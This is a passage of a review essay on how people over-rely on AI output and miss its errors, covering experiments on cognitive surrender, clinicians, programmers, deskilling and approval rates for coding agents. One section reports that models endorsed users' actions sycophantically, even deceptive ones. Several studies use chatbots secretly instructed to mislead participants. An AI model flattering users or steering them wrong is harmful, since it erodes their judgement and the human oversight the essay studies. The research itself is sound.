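In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied a chatbot that people were free to ignore. Their theory adds AI to the intuitive System 1 and the deliberate System 2 as a "System 3" outside the brain. In what they call cognitive offloading, a person gives System 3 part of a problem and keeps thinking about the rest, as when she uses a calculator while planning a budget. In cognitive surrender, she takes its answer and stops thinking. They also describe an "autopilot" route, in which she adopts the AI's answer without ever thinking about the problem.

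They tested this with seven problems from the cognitive reflection test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

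The first experiment had 359 participants, and those with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they gave its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent if it was wrong. The second figure overstates how much the chatbot misled them, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and some participants would have made the same mistake alone.

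People without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. People with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. A wrong chatbot therefore reduced the number of right answers by about 30 per cent, even though people ignored it nearly half the time.

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested whether time pressure changed this by giving some participants only 30 seconds for each problem. The third, with 450 people, tested rewards and feedback by giving some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and telling them immediately whether they had been right. Everyone also solved one problem without the chatbot, as a baseline. The table shows how people who consulted the chatbot at least twice did on the other problems.

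| Condition | Baseline: everyone, without AI | Frequent users, AI right | Frequent users, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 84.8% | 40.6% |

Time pressure made people worse at the problems with or without the AI. The chatbot more than made up for this when it was right, but they solved only about one problem in eight when it was wrong.

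Reward and feedback together more than doubled how often people rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, from 20 to 42 per cent, and Shaw and Nave conclude that the combination reduced surrender. But it also made people much better at solving problems alone. With or without it, frequent users facing a wrong chatbot did about 63 per cent as well as the baseline for working alone. By this measure, people caught more errors but still missed about the same share of those they could have caught. The baseline rests on a single problem per person, so the similarity between the two conditions may be partly luck. The same participants got both reward and feedback, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

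Shaw and Nave pooled 9,593 answers from 1,372 people. In 73 per cent of the cases where someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the person gave its wrong answer, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. That would include anyone who worked through the chatbot's explanation carefully and was fooled by it, so the figure doesn't measure how little people thought. People who trusted AI more were more likely to repeat its wrong answers, while those who enjoyed thinking or did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

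These experiments show that people can miss bad output even when they remember getting it from a chatbot. The participants may have come to feel that the chatbot's answers were their own, as the theory allows, but the experiments didn't test this.

### An unreliable assistant can still pay

The same experiment contains a good argument for using AI. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by about 15 when it was wrong. If the chance that it is right is *p*, the average change is

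25*p* − 15(1 − *p*) = 40*p* − 15.

This is positive when *p* is greater than 15/40, or 37.5 per cent. The chatbot in the experiment was right about half the time, so the formula predicts a gain of 5 points. This matches the overall result, in which people with access to the chatbot solved about 51 per cent of the problems and people without it solved 46 per cent.

People were right 46 per cent of the time on their own and slightly more often with the AI, even though the AI was right less often than they were. If they had consulted it at random and always copied its answer, it would have needed to match their 46 per cent to avoid lowering their score. They did better partly because they rejected more of its wrong answers than its right ones, and perhaps also because they consulted it on problems they couldn't solve.

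The 37.5 per cent threshold shouldn't be applied unchanged to other tasks. It assumes that people would treat a chatbot that was nearly always wrong, or nearly always right, just as they treated this one, and that every mistake is equally bad. Still, current assistants are right far more than 37.5 per cent of the time on most questions people ask them, so someone who wants as many right answers as possible will usually gain by using one.

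### What the average hides

Suppose the analyst's department gets 1,000 suggestions from its software in a month, 20 of them are bad, and staff accept all the good ones. If they catch 60 per cent of the bad ones, 8 get through, and the department handles 99.2 per cent of the suggestions correctly. If they catch only 20 per cent, 16 get through, and the department still handles 98.4 per cent correctly.

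Overall accuracy has barely moved, but twice as many bad suggestions now reach the council, and staff catch a third as many as before. The head of the department would have trouble finding this out, because a clean audit would be only weak evidence that her staff were careful. An expert who rechecked 100 random decisions would find no mistakes 45 per cent of the time with the careful staff and 20 per cent of the time with the careless ones.

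A better AI model wouldn't necessarily help either. If an update cut the number of bad suggestions from 20 to 10, but staff relaxed so much that they caught 20 per cent instead of 60, 8 would get through, as before. Accepting less checking instead of fewer errors might be reasonable if it saved a great deal of time, but somebody in the department should know that this is the trade they are making.

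*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists saw an AI prediction in 5,264 cases, and the prediction was wrong in 120 of them. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 cases (0.6 per cent), and only 12 (0.2 per cent of all cases) met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. The tool improved diagnoses more often than it worsened them, which is reassuring. But pathologists could adopt an AI error only where the AI had made one, and those 12 cases are one in ten of the 120 wrong predictions.

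The same caution applies to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above 25 per cent. Across 560 assessments, AI advice turned a right judgement into a wrong one 38 times, which the researchers report as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate among cases where it was wrong must have been higher. The advice corrected a wrong judgement only 29 times, so on this count it did more harm than good. Time pressure did not change the 7 per cent rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

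### Physicians who get wrong advice

Training in AI's weaknesses did not fully protect physicians from its errors in a 2025 trial. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial's 44 participants, physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

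If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. The course did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice. It may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. It also had no group that worked without AI, so it shows that physicians did worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not how many errors they would have avoided alone.

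Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, dealt with that problem by having 46 physicians answer each question about skin disease before seeing an AI system's answer. The system, CORA, searches medical texts and cites them. The physicians could then change their own answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

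In 48 cases a physician had been right and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of them. This happened even though the physicians, unlike the analyst, had the advantage of reaching a view before seeing the AI's. When their own answer had been wrong and CORA's was right, they adopted CORA's only 64 per cent of the time. So they weren't deferring blindly, but following CORA every time would have gained them more right answers than it lost.

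In many of these cases, the citations seem to have determined whether physicians kept their right answer. When physicians judged that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Physicians were evidently checking the sources, and this worked well when they found a mismatch. But the citations may not be why physicians gave up their right answers in the other cases. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign citations at random, and the wrong answers that seemed to have support may have been more plausible.

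AI explanations don't seem to solve the problem. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy to 61.7 per cent. Adding explanations raised it to only 63.9 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians benefited from a model's list of possible diagnoses, but biased answers removed much of the benefit, and having the model reason further didn't restore it.

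Most of these physicians were reading an answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested something much closer to inline completion. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In about half, an assistant listened and kept an updated list of possible diagnoses on screen while the doctor was still asking questions. In the rest, it produced the same kind of list but the doctor couldn't see it.

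That hidden list shows how often doctors make the AI's mistakes without seeing its suggestions. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, 55.8 per cent of the doctors who could see it made the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 38.8 per cent of those who couldn't. The assistant therefore accounted for at most 17 of those 55.8 percentage points, and even that difference could be chance, since it wasn't statistically significant. The assistant did improve diagnosis overall, raising the share of consultations in which the right answer was among the doctor's top three from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

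*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared physicians' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot called PreA. It found no detectable difference in history-taking, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers take this as evidence that physicians weren't simply copying the chatbot's assessments. The result does count against wholesale copying, but if the chatbot was usually right, physicians who copied it would have written much the same notes as physicians who thought for themselves.

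### Programmers who stop reading the code

Programmers can run the code an AI writes but still lose the ability to judge it, as software engineering students describe in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026). One student had used AI for the database and server code, which were new to them, and it "started changing a ton of things at once" until the student could no longer tell whether it was on the right track. When others got stuck, they asked the AI for more instead of repairing their own understanding. A novice in one of the focus groups felt ashamed of having to rely on it.

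Each change the students accepted without understanding made the next one harder to judge, though they plainly weren't mistaking the AI's work for their own. Like the developers who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they treat passed tests as proof, the students can say when they stopped checking but can't identify what they missed. Measuring that would take an experiment in which researchers plant faults in AI-written code and compare reviewers who wrote the surrounding program themselves with reviewers who let the AI write it.

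### Learning that an assistant is bad

People might still protect themselves by learning which assistants to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

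When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to agree with the helpful model 67 per cent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, they didn't learn which model to rely on. The consistently wrong model persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the consistently right one 38 per cent.

Even with feedback, people were still misled on questions they were unsure about. In the first experiment, the model had been told to mislead participants. After four conversations in which they found out it had been wrong, it still persuaded them on the fifth question 61 per cent of the time. About 40 per cent would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were initially. These participants knew the model was often wrong, but they thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them.

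These rates are probably near the upper end, because the model was trying to persuade and an ordinary assistant with a bad answer isn't. But if people can't recognize a model that is wrong about physics every time unless somebody marks its answers, the analyst has little chance of recognizing one that leans towards budgets.

The experiments also bear on Mercier's confidence in human vigilance, since participants agreed with AI advisers more often than with human ones (83 per cent against 65). More encouragingly, Jones and colleagues and Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy thinking resisted best, whereas Carrillo and colleagues found that language models persuaded such people more easily. Perhaps enjoying thinking helps when a problem has an answer one can work out, and helps less on political questions, where there is always another interesting argument.

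### Confidence as a guide to what needs checking

People who know when they are likely to be wrong can focus their checking on those cases. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people with the chatbot were on average 77 per cent confident in their answers, compared with 65 per cent for people without it, although the chatbot was wrong half the time. In the third, participants were no less confident when the chatbot had misled them than when it had helped. More confident answers were still somewhat more likely to be right, but the AI had raised confidence overall.

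Fernandes and colleagues tested how accurately people using AI judge their own performance on logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test. Koch's *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes their two experiments, which had 246 and 452 participants. In the first, people using a language model scored about 3 points higher than a normal baseline but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. The Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers usually overestimate themselves the most, flattened or disappeared with AI use.

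Stronger users are overconfident too, so an organization cannot rely on them to check weaker users' work. Koch suggests that people judge themselves by the quality of what they produce, and with AI everyone produces something that looks good.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), by contrast, found that using AI made no reliable difference to how accurately people judged their own performance. After a final test, 704 people predicted how many of the six questions they had answered correctly, and on average every group slightly underestimated its score. People's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones about equally well in every group. The studies used different tasks, so AI may inflate people's confidence on some kinds of work but not others.

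AI advice may also keep people from noticing that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants who received AI advice were less willing to admit they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. Someone who admits she doesn't know may look for another source, but someone who has just read a confident answer feels no need to. However, the researchers had picked questions on which the AI was nearly always wrong, and replacing "I don't know" with an answer that is usually right would often be an improvement.

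### Repeating the AI's mistakes without the AI

In the studies so far, users' errors stopped when the AI's advice stopped. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's mistakes after it stops advising them. Volunteers diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue made of dark and light cells. The rule might be, for example, that a patient had the disease if there were more dark cells than light. Some volunteers saw a label above each picture, supposedly from an AI. The label was wrong for every picture with 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light, and right for all the others.

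The task was easy, and volunteers working alone misjudged only about 6 per cent of the 40/60 pictures. In the second experiment, volunteers who saw the AI's labels misjudged 35 per cent of these pictures. After the labels were removed, they still misjudged 18 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for volunteers who had never seen a label. Their answers were also biased in the same direction as the AI's errors on new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, even though the AI had never advised them on such pictures.

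In a third experiment, Vicente and Matute found that doing the task alone first did not protect people, as they had expected it would. Volunteers who started alone misjudged 7 per cent of the critical pictures. When the AI's labels appeared, the same people misjudged 37 per cent, the same rate as those who had used the AI from the start. Because they had done so much better alone, this is a clear case of people missing errors they would otherwise catch.

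Knowing that the AI made mistakes did not help much either. About 81 per cent of participants in that experiment said they had noticed errors, but they evidently still missed many others.

The volunteers had practised the task beforehand, but each new picture came with the AI's label attached, so they saw its answer before they could form their own. The result therefore doesn't show that forming one's own view first is useless. The analyst who has framed a hundred memos unaided is in the same position as the volunteers when grey text appears in the next one. The physicians who used CORA committed to an answer on every case before seeing the AI's, which is a different kind of protection, though an incomplete one.

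### From errors to slant

Everyone in these experiments could in principle have caught the mistake by counting the cells or doing the sum. People often can't check misaligned output so directly. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer to this case, because it used an AI with a bias that people could not detect from any single answer.

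Researchers showed people 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people said "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it said "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. The human answers were noisy, so the network could predict them better by relying on the one regularity it could find, the bias towards "more sad", and this exaggerated the bias.

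New participants then judged each group of faces, saw the network's answer, and could revise their own. In the judgements they made before seeing its answer, they at first called about half of the groups more sad, which was the correct proportion, but by the last block of trials they called 61 per cent more sad. They had learned the network's bias and were applying it without being prompted. This did not happen when the advice came from other people. The network had more influence partly because it was more biased and more consistent than people are, and partly because participants believed its answers came from an AI. Those who believed the answers came from a human picked up less of its bias.

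The participants were in much the same position as the analyst. Any one answer about 12 faces glimpsed for half a second is defensible, just as any one mention of cost is, so they could have detected the slant only by keeping a tally. After enough exposure they also lost the means of detecting it, because their own sense of a neutral answer had shifted too. Elsewhere in the study, Glickman and Sharot found that advice from an accurate network improved people's judgements in the same way, so learning from a consistent adviser is a good habit that leads to errors when the adviser is biased.

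Users can prefer slanted output when it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving somebody. In two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, participants rated the flattering answers as higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

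These participants may have noticed that the model's answers favored them, but they didn't treat this as a defect. A physician who accepts a wrong diagnosis will agree that it was wrong once she sees the biopsy, but someone told that she was right to stop speaking to her sister has no such test, and the answer seemed particularly good to her. Jones and colleagues likewise found, using questions with right and wrong answers, that flattering the participant was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

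The results on errors probably understate how much slanted output people miss, because slant gives them less to check than an error does, brings no feedback, and may be pleasant. The main reason to doubt this is that people with firm opinions can compare a slanted suggestion with their own views. But in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, most of the people who disagreed with the slanted assistant didn't call it unbalanced.

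### Whether closer integration makes people miss more

None of these experiments compares how many bad suggestions people catch inside their work with how many of the same suggestions they catch in a separate window. The worry about integrated assistance depends on that comparison.

A few studies come close to testing this. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians who used AI for a first opinion with clinicians who used it for a second. Both arrangements improved diagnosis over conventional resources, according to the summary in *AI Consilium* (2026). The comparison varies when clinicians use the AI, which is a large part of what integration means. But an overall diagnostic score is an average, so it can stay high even if clinicians catch fewer of the AI's mistakes.

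Jones and colleagues compared conversations with bare hints, such as "the assistant thinks the answer is A", and found conversations much more persuasive. A conversation is a closer form of help than a hint, but it also contains arguments, which may explain the difference. The live diagnostic assistant in Spain appeared while the doctor was still thinking, as inline completion does, but the doctors who didn't see it got no AI help. Testing whether integration matters would have required giving some of them the assistant's list after the consultation.

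Comparing results across studies doesn't settle whether timing makes a difference either. Volunteers who saw the AI's label along with the picture got 37 per cent of the critical pictures wrong, and physicians who answered before seeing CORA's advice gave up 35 per cent of their right answers when the advice was wrong. These figures are close, but the tasks were very different. The volunteers were judging coloured squares, which they could do almost perfectly alone, while the physicians were answering hard questions about skin disease, on which changing one's mind is often sensible.

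## Does the ability to check decline with long use?

Most of the experiments in which people missed an AI's errors lasted a single session, but the analyst may use her software for years. Her checking could get worse over that time. She might lose the skill she needs to recognise a fault, and so miss a slanted phrase even when she has time to read it slowly. Or she might keep the skill but stop using it because hundreds of earlier suggestions were fine.

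A user who has lost the skill to check AI suggestions needs practice, while one who has stopped checking needs a reason to look. A warning that a particular draft contains a bad suggestion would help only the second user. A fall in performance usually doesn't show which has happened.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most direct evidence of a decline comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using an AI system in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used the system only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

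In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4 per cent in the 648 colonoscopies they did without it. The estimate of the fall has a wide margin of uncertainty, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for direct evidence that AI deskills clinicians and found only this study.

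The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning some doctors to work without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the drop in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. The drop was about the same size after adjusting for age and sex.

Workload is harder to rule out. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting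 the bowel, which would have helped settle this.

On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, still below the 28.4 per cent they had found without it a few months earlier. This could be because their skills had declined and the AI made up for about half of the loss, or because a heavier workload had lowered detection every day, with or without AI.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose it in three months, and wonders whether the doctors had changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues also attribute the result mainly to attention. They think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI's help.

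A Norwegian trial tested whether any such effect lasts. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before, 26.7 per cent during and 27.2 per cent after. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent during and 36.3 per cent after. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' rate after using AI was no better or worse than their rate before it.

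The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the effect seems more like a habit of not looking than a lost skill, though a lost skill might also return with practice.

The Norwegian result isn't strong enough to dismiss the Polish one. The AI had never improved the experienced doctors' detection, so they may not have relied on it much. Their results are also consistent with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues describe another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection didn't decline over three years of AI use. But doctors can improve over three years anyway, which could hide some of the harm caused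 by the AI.

### Skills that people never acquire

A beginner has little skill to lose, but may never acquire it if an AI does the work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly a thousand high school students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Some practised mathematics with a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT, some used a version with safeguards for learning, and the rest had no AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the group without AI on the practice problems, but 17 per cent lower on an exam that everyone took unaided.

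*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiment, which took place over four 90-minute sessions at a school in Turkey. Most students with the ordinary chatbot asked it for the answer. The chatbot was right only 51 per cent of the time, and students copied its mistakes. They still thought they had learned as much as the students without AI, so they had no reason to change how they practised.

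Some students may have done badly because they learned wrong methods from the chatbot, rather than because they missed out on practice. According to The Hechinger Report, its method for solving a problem was wrong 42 per cent of the time. Students with the safeguarded version did about as well on the exam as those without AI, but that version both gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solutions to work from, so either difference could have protected them. Current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so students are less likely to learn wrong methods from them but more tempted to copy.

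Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial at Anthropic with 52 adults who already knew how to program. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. (The paper gives this as 17 per cent, although 4.15 is about 15 per cent of 27.) The assistant users weren't reliably faster at the tasks either.

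The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the finding and diagnosing of errors in code. A person reviewing an AI's program needs this skill more than almost any other. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, so they had more practice at debugging. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so this result is less certain than the overall gap.

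Among participants who had the assistant, scores varied greatly with how they used it. Four people left all the coding to it, finished fastest and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Another four repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code, and averaged 24 per cent despite taking the longest. Seven asked only about concepts, fixed their own errors and averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the ones who asked about concepts might have learned more whichever approach they took.

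Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with autocomplete or coding agents, because someone who types a question to a chatbot at least has to think about what to ask. This seems plausible for autocomplete, which requires no question, but they didn't test it.

Both trials tested people soon after they had used the AI. Two analyses of existing records cover years of real use, but with less control over who used AI and how. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 people who practised on the competitive programming site Codeforces between 2018 and 2025. A pattern of practice that the study links to AI use was associated with slower skill growth, except among people who had been on the rosters of two leading international contests. The study suggests that such contests, which forbid AI, select for people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it.

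*PAUSE* (2026) describes the other analysis, of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI could do for them, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained.

### The study of essay writers' brains

The study of essay writers that Mitchell and colleagues cite is *Your Brain on ChatGPT* by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), which popularised the term "cognitive debt". Over three sessions, 54 people in three groups of 18 wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The researchers recorded the electrical activity of their brains through electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). In a fourth session, 18 participants switched, so that ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

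The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity at different electrodes is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. Some of these differences seemed to persist when they wrote unaided in the fourth session.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in their *Comment on* the study, argue for a more cautious reading. They calculate that a study with this design would need about 159 participants. The original researchers also ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without clearly explaining how they corrected for running so many. With 1,000 tests and the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 50 would look significant by chance. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

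Weaker connectivity is also hard to interpret. Stanković and colleagues point out that it could reflect lower motivation or a different strategy. They also note that the paper counted links that were stronger in one group than another, which doesn't show that either group's brain activity was weak overall. People who used the search engine were as good at quoting their essays as people with no tools, which doesn't fit well with the idea that more help means more cognitive debt.

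Unsurprisingly, people have trouble quoting sentences they didn't write. The study gives some reason to think that people engage less with an essay when they write it with ChatGPT, but it didn't test whether they could spot a bad argument, either during the four months of sessions or afterwards. Each person wrote only three or four essays in that time, so it isn't a study of heavy use.

### What coding agents' users approve

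It is easier to observe that users have stopped checking than that they have lost the ability to check, because software can record what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks permission before each action by default, but users can have it approve actions automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published in February 2026, found that new users had all actions approved automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. After 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent, according to Blockchain News.

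Users who still approve actions one at a time seem to refuse few of them. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve 93 per cent of agents' permission requests. This fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, and they quote research describing developers as "cognitively distant from the code they must review". But we would also expect careful users of a good agent to approve most requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and its user refuses 70. Her approval rate would be 93 per cent whether she caught all 20 harmful requests or refused 70 at random and caught one or two.

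Anthropic's data also suggest a more favourable reading. Blockchain News reports that new users interrupt Claude Code in about 5 per cent of turns, while experienced users interrupt it in about 9 per cent. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.) Anthropic says in its summary that experienced users stop reviewing each action and intervene "only when needed". This may be better oversight, because someone who approves forty commands separately can easily miss that the agent has misunderstood the whole task, while someone following the run as a whole may notice and stop it.

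However, the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for this. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop the agent by refusing one, so she seldom needs to interrupt. After she switches to automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop it, so she may interrupt more often even if she is no more watchful.

Counting interruptions by turn could also mislead, because experienced users may give the agent longer jobs. If turns contain 10 actions for new users and 30 for experienced users, new users who interrupt 5 per cent of turns interrupt once every 200 actions, while experienced users who interrupt 9 per cent interrupt only once every 333. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

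Some of the change may have causes other than fatigue or judgement. The Greek Courier's reprint of Anthropic's text (2026) includes the caveat that users may be changing the default setting to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. To show that experienced users step in at better moments, researchers would need to know which of the agent's actions were harmful and how many of those the users stopped.

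### A study that could tell the two apart

None of these studies followed people over months of AI use and measured how well they detected bad AI output. The colonoscopy studies come closest, because a doctor who can't find a growth unaided won't notice when the AI misses it. But they didn't count how many of the AI's misses doctors caught. Anthropic's logs and the records from Codeforces and the tutoring program also cover real use over months or years, but they show what people did or learned, not which AI mistakes they noticed. The trial with students lasted four lessons, and the trial with programmers lasted a single session.

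*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this gap is hard to fill. Experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not on the scale of everyday use. Companies' usage data have that scale but don't show what people can do without AI. Research on AI's long-term effects is also at an early stage. In *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) found 584 empirical papers on such effects. Only 21 of them concerned AI, and those relied heavily on self-reports.

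A better study might recruit several hundred officials who don't yet use a writing assistant and give it to a random half of them for a year. At the start, halfway through and at the end, everyone would work with the assistant for a day, and the researchers would plant occasional false or slanted suggestions among its usual ones. They would count how many planted suggestions and how many good ones each official rejected, since someone who rejects everything isn't exercising judgement. The planted suggestions would need to be equally hard to spot each time, because otherwise a newer AI model with subtler faults could make the officials seem to have got worse.

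On each occasion, the officials would also review a second set of drafts after being told that some contained bad suggestions, with a reward for finding them. Suppose at the start they catch 60 per cent of the planted suggestions in ordinary work and 80 per cent when told to look. If after a year of use they catch 40 per cent in ordinary work but still catch 80 per cent when told to look, they are checking less. If they also catch only 50 per cent when told to look, they have lost some of the skill. Comparing them with the officials who went without the assistant would show how much of any change would have happened anyway.

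The researchers could then take the assistant away for a month and repeat both tests to see whether any decline fades, as Pedersen and colleagues suspect. The month away matters because Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors who were still using AI on other days, and Vicente and Matute found that people can keep making an AI's mistakes after it stops advising them, at least for a while.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI for a year would be difficult. Programmers in the pilots for Shen and Tamkin's trial had tasks that took little more than an hour. Even so, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it in an early pilot, and about a quarter did in a second pilot with stricter instructions.

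## Which designs and which training make people check again?

A writer who rejects every AI suggestion avoids the slanted ones but also loses the good ones. A remedy for careless checking should therefore lead people to reject more bad output without rejecting more good output. It should also not be so slow or annoying that they stop using it.

Few remedies manage all of this, so it helps to weigh the bad suggestions each one stops against the good ones it loses. Suppose again that the analyst's department gets 1,000 suggestions a month, 20 of them bad, and that staff catch 4 of the 20. A new design raises this to 12, but staff also start rejecting 5 per cent of the good suggestions, or 49. Stopping 8 more bad suggestions is worth losing 49 good ones only if accepting a bad suggestion does more than about six times as much harm as rejecting a good one. This is probably true of inline completion,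 because a writer who rejects a good phrase only has to type her own. The design looks less worthwhile for physicians, because rejecting a correct diagnosis can harm the patient.

### Answering first, waiting, or asking for help

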